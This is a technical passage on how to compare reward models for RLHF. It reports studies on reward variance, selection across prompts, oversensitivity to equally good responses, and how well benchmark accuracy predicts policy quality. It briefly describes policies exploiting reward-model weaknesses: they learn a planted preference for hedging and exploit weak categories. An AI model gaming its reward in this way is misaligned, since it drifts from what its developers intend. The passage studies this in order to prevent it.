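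The last two rewards rank every response identically, so counting disagreements could not distinguish them. Yet training on the version with shrunken gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the learned reward models even worked better than training on the true reward. That advantage didn't last, because the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could then fall.

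After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83 across the six reward models. For accuracy on the policy's own responses, it was −0.28, but that figure depends heavily on the artificial sixth model. Accuracy on the policy's responses and reward variance ranked the five ordinary models in the same order, so it is impossible to tell from those five which of the two mattered. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, 0.94.

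High variance alone does not ensure that training raises the true reward. In a second experiment with four public reward models, a two-billion-parameter Gemma model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own reward, but the true reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between policies.

### Mistakes that help training

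Some lost disagreements may even be good for the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which responses gain probability during training. A response with an above-average reward gains probability at a rate that also depends on how likely it already is, so a mediocre response that the policy gives often can crowd out an excellent one that it gives rarely.

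They simulated this with five possible responses. The excellent one had a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5 to 15%, the mediocre one had a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 50%, and the other three had a reward of −1. Training on these true rewards first concentrated the policy on the mediocre response, where it stalled. When they changed the mediocre response's reward to −1, an error, the policy moved straight towards the excellent one. So a reward model could be wrong in every disagreement over whether a mediocre response is better than a bad one and still train the better policy.

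The proof covers a single prompt and a very simple policy, but Shang and colleagues also found the effect in a real language model. They asked Qwen3 1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints in each response, one of them much easier than the other. When the policy earned half a point for each constraint, it could learn only the easier one. When it earned a point only for satisfying both, it could learn both, but in about half of the runs it learned neither. Withholding reward from mediocre responses is risky when excellent ones are so rare that the policy may never find them.

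### The same choices within prompts but not across them

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, by scoring responses to many prompts and keeping the highest-scoring ones. Bradley–Terry training allows an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, and this constant can change which responses are kept. Suppose one prompt has responses of quality 4 and 3, another has responses of quality 2 and 1, and model A's scores equal these qualities. Model B's scores are the same, except that both responses to the second prompt score 4 points higher. Both models give the higher score to the same response for each prompt, so d = 0. But a developer who keeps the top two of the four responses will keep those of quality 4 and 3 with model A, and those of quality 2 and 1 with model B.

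*Poolwise* measures the effect on real data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with four responses per prompt, each rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They scored all 1,512 responses with six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and kept the top 30%. The kept responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for the whole pool and 3.73 for the best possible selection.

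They then adjusted the scores for each prompt by subtracting the reward model's average score on twelve other responses to that prompt. This doesn't change any choice between responses to the same prompt, but it replaced between 23% and 50% of the kept responses. The average rating of the kept responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the newer of two Skywork models, half of the kept responses changed, and the new ones had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the old ones. Because only half changed, the overall average fell by half of that difference, or 0.33. The quality gap is calculated the same way, but with discordant contexts instead of replaced responses.

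The subtraction did harm because some prompts had better responses than others, and the raw scores partly reflected this. About a quarter of the variation in HelpSteer's ratings lies between prompts. On a separate set of 541 prompts where a program checks whether responses follow instructions, the subtraction lowered the pass rate of kept responses by 6 to 11 percentage points.

A second experiment shows that a comparison within prompts can favour the wrong model for this use. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models on HelpSteer ratings, with and without a loss term that pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating. They used two sizes of Qwen3 and five random seeds, and tested the models on 1,123 new prompts.

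| Model size | Pair accuracy within prompts, with / without the term | Advantage of the term in the average rating of kept responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 73.4% / 74.2% | 0.095 points |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 75.3% / 76.1% | 0.118 points |

At both sizes, the models without the term ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better but kept lower-rated responses overall. The advantage was positive for every seed, and its intervals exclude zero.

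The setting matters in the other direction too. In another comparison, models trained on the correct average for each prompt kept responses that were 0.078 points better than those kept by models trained on averages shuffled between prompts. In best-of-four selection, the advantage was only 0.021 points, and its interval included zero. The two kinds of model ordered 16% of pairs within prompts differently, which is no more than retraining one of them with the same settings would produce.

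These results concern ratings of the kept data, and each HelpSteer response has only one rater. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned models on data filtered with and without the subtraction and detected no difference. The constants don't affect some kinds of training. In the exact RLHF solution, for instance, a constant multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, so it cancels.

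### Disagreements between equally good responses

A language model asked to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019 could correctly answer Juan Sebastián Cabal or Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles together. An early Skywork reward model scores Cabal at −15.4 and Farah at −19.3, while ArmoRM scores Farah very slightly higher. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this prompt in *Discretizing Reward Models* to illustrate what they call oversensitivity, or giving different scores to equally good responses.

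They replace accuracy with two measures, which both depend on a tolerance ε:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two responses scores higher by more than ε.
- Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses have scores within ε of each other.

If one response in every test pair is better, accuracy measures only how well a reward model tells the better response from the worse one. A comparison that records ties gives both reward models equal credit for Cabal and Farah. That is correct for best-of-n selection, where either response is acceptable. In training, though, the policy can learn a reward model's consistent preference between equally good responses.

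To test this, the team trained reward models on two kinds of preference pairs. In most pairs, one response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the rest (10% or 20%, depending on the version), both responses were equally correct, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". Policies trained with these reward models got better at following instructions at first, then got worse. In the 20% version, they also hedged far too much. One answered a riddle with "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar but most likely a Casino".

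The proposed remedy scores each response four times with small random parts of the network switched off, to measure how much the score varies. It then groups responses whose scores probably differ by less than a set amount, and gives each group a whole-number reward. The table shows the effect on the Ties domain of RewardBench 2, where many prompts have several correct responses.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, before / after grouping | Specificity, before / after grouping |
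|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% / 97.4% | 42.4% / 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% / 96.0% | 45.2% / 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% / 82.6% | 41.4% / 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% / 85.4% | 35.4% / 56.0% |

Before grouping, all four models nearly always scored correct responses above incorrect ones, but more than half of the time they gave equally good responses scores that differed by more than the tolerance. Grouping reduced this oversensitivity, but it also made the models somewhat worse at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones, and GRM much worse.

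Viswanathan and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each reward model, before and after grouping, at two settings of the KL penalty and with three seeds. Of 24 comparisons on mathematics and instruction following, grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in ten, and they count none as significantly worse. But with Skywork V2 and the higher penalty, the average score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of the three runs collapsed. This drop didn't count as significant because the spread between runs was so wide.

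This work also qualifies the finding about reward variance. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that variance between good and bad responses helps training, while variance between equally good responses gives the policy something irrelevant to pursue. The hedging experiment supports this, though its irrelevant preference was planted and easy to learn. A team comparing two reward models could check the tied contexts for similar preferences. If A's choices there are consistently longer or more hedged than B's, the two models may train policies with different habits, even though both get equal credit on every tie.

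### Do test results predict better policies?

In 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* used public votes to study this question. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B separately with each of nine reward models, changing nothing else. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the highest-scoring response to a prompt became the preferred response in a training pair. The team trained with DPO, which adjusts a policy directly on such pairs without reinforcement learning. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes over six days.

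| Reward model | Accuracy at picking correct responses | Arena score of the trained policy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 61% | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| Nemotron 340B | 61% | 1172 (1163–1180) |
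| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56% | 1173 (1163–1182) |

The policy had an Arena score of 1178 before training, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. The correlation between the last two columns is about 0.6, but there are large exceptions. For example, the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter one but trained a clearly worse policy.

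Accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena score best, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the score better than its average did, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit any weak area. This is a reason to check w in every category before choosing a reward model. However, with only nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team had tried many combinations of measures and categories.

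Newer evidence is less encouraging. In April 2026, Shang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback prompts to train four small policies with each of 13 reward models, running every combination three times. ArmoRM again stood in for people's preferences. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy on prompts from the training set and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 for every policy.

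Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains even less well, and correlated negatively with them. Shang and colleagues had relabelled both sets with ArmoRM, so the difference came from the prompts and responses rather than the labels. Testing on data from the wrong source made accuracy a worse predictor even though the labels matched the goal exactly.

They also tried an accuracy measure that ignores a wrong ranking if every dispreferred response scores below the reward model's average score for the policy's own responses. Such responses tend to lose probability during training, so ranking them too high should do little harm. This measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, though its correlations also stayed below 0.4. A team could apply the same rule to its disagreements by separately reporting those where A ranked the responses wrongly but scored the dispreferred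 one below this average.

None of these studies tests whether the discordant win share, w, predicts better policies. With two responses per context and no ties, w and accuracy always favour the same model, so w cannot predict the winning policy any better than accuracy does. The open questions are whether the size of w predicts how much better a policy will be, and whether w on particular kinds of disagreement predicts more than overall w. Data like those of Shang and colleagues could help answer them, since 13 reward models make 78 pairs for each policy, though the pairs overlap.

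### What to measure beside the win share

The right additions depend on the use.

| Use | Most direct comparison | Also measure |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | The models' picks from n of the policy's responses | How the result changes with n |
| Filtering data across prompts | Average quality of the responses each model keeps | The share of kept responses that differ |
| Training a policy | Disagreements on the policy's responses to the training prompts | Reward variance on a common scale, specificity on tied responses, and w in the weakest categories |

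Measuring reward variance requires only several responses per prompt from the policy, without labels. Measuring specificity also requires human judgments, because it uses contexts where people rated responses equally good. Labelling that allows ties will already have produced these.

For training, these measures are still indirect, so a team with the resources should run a short trial with each reward model. Both trials should start from the same policy and use the same prompts, with several seeds each. People, or a judge unrelated to either reward model, can then compare the two policies' responses to new prompts. The team can also save responses from partway through each run and compare the reward models again on those, since disagreement can grow during training.
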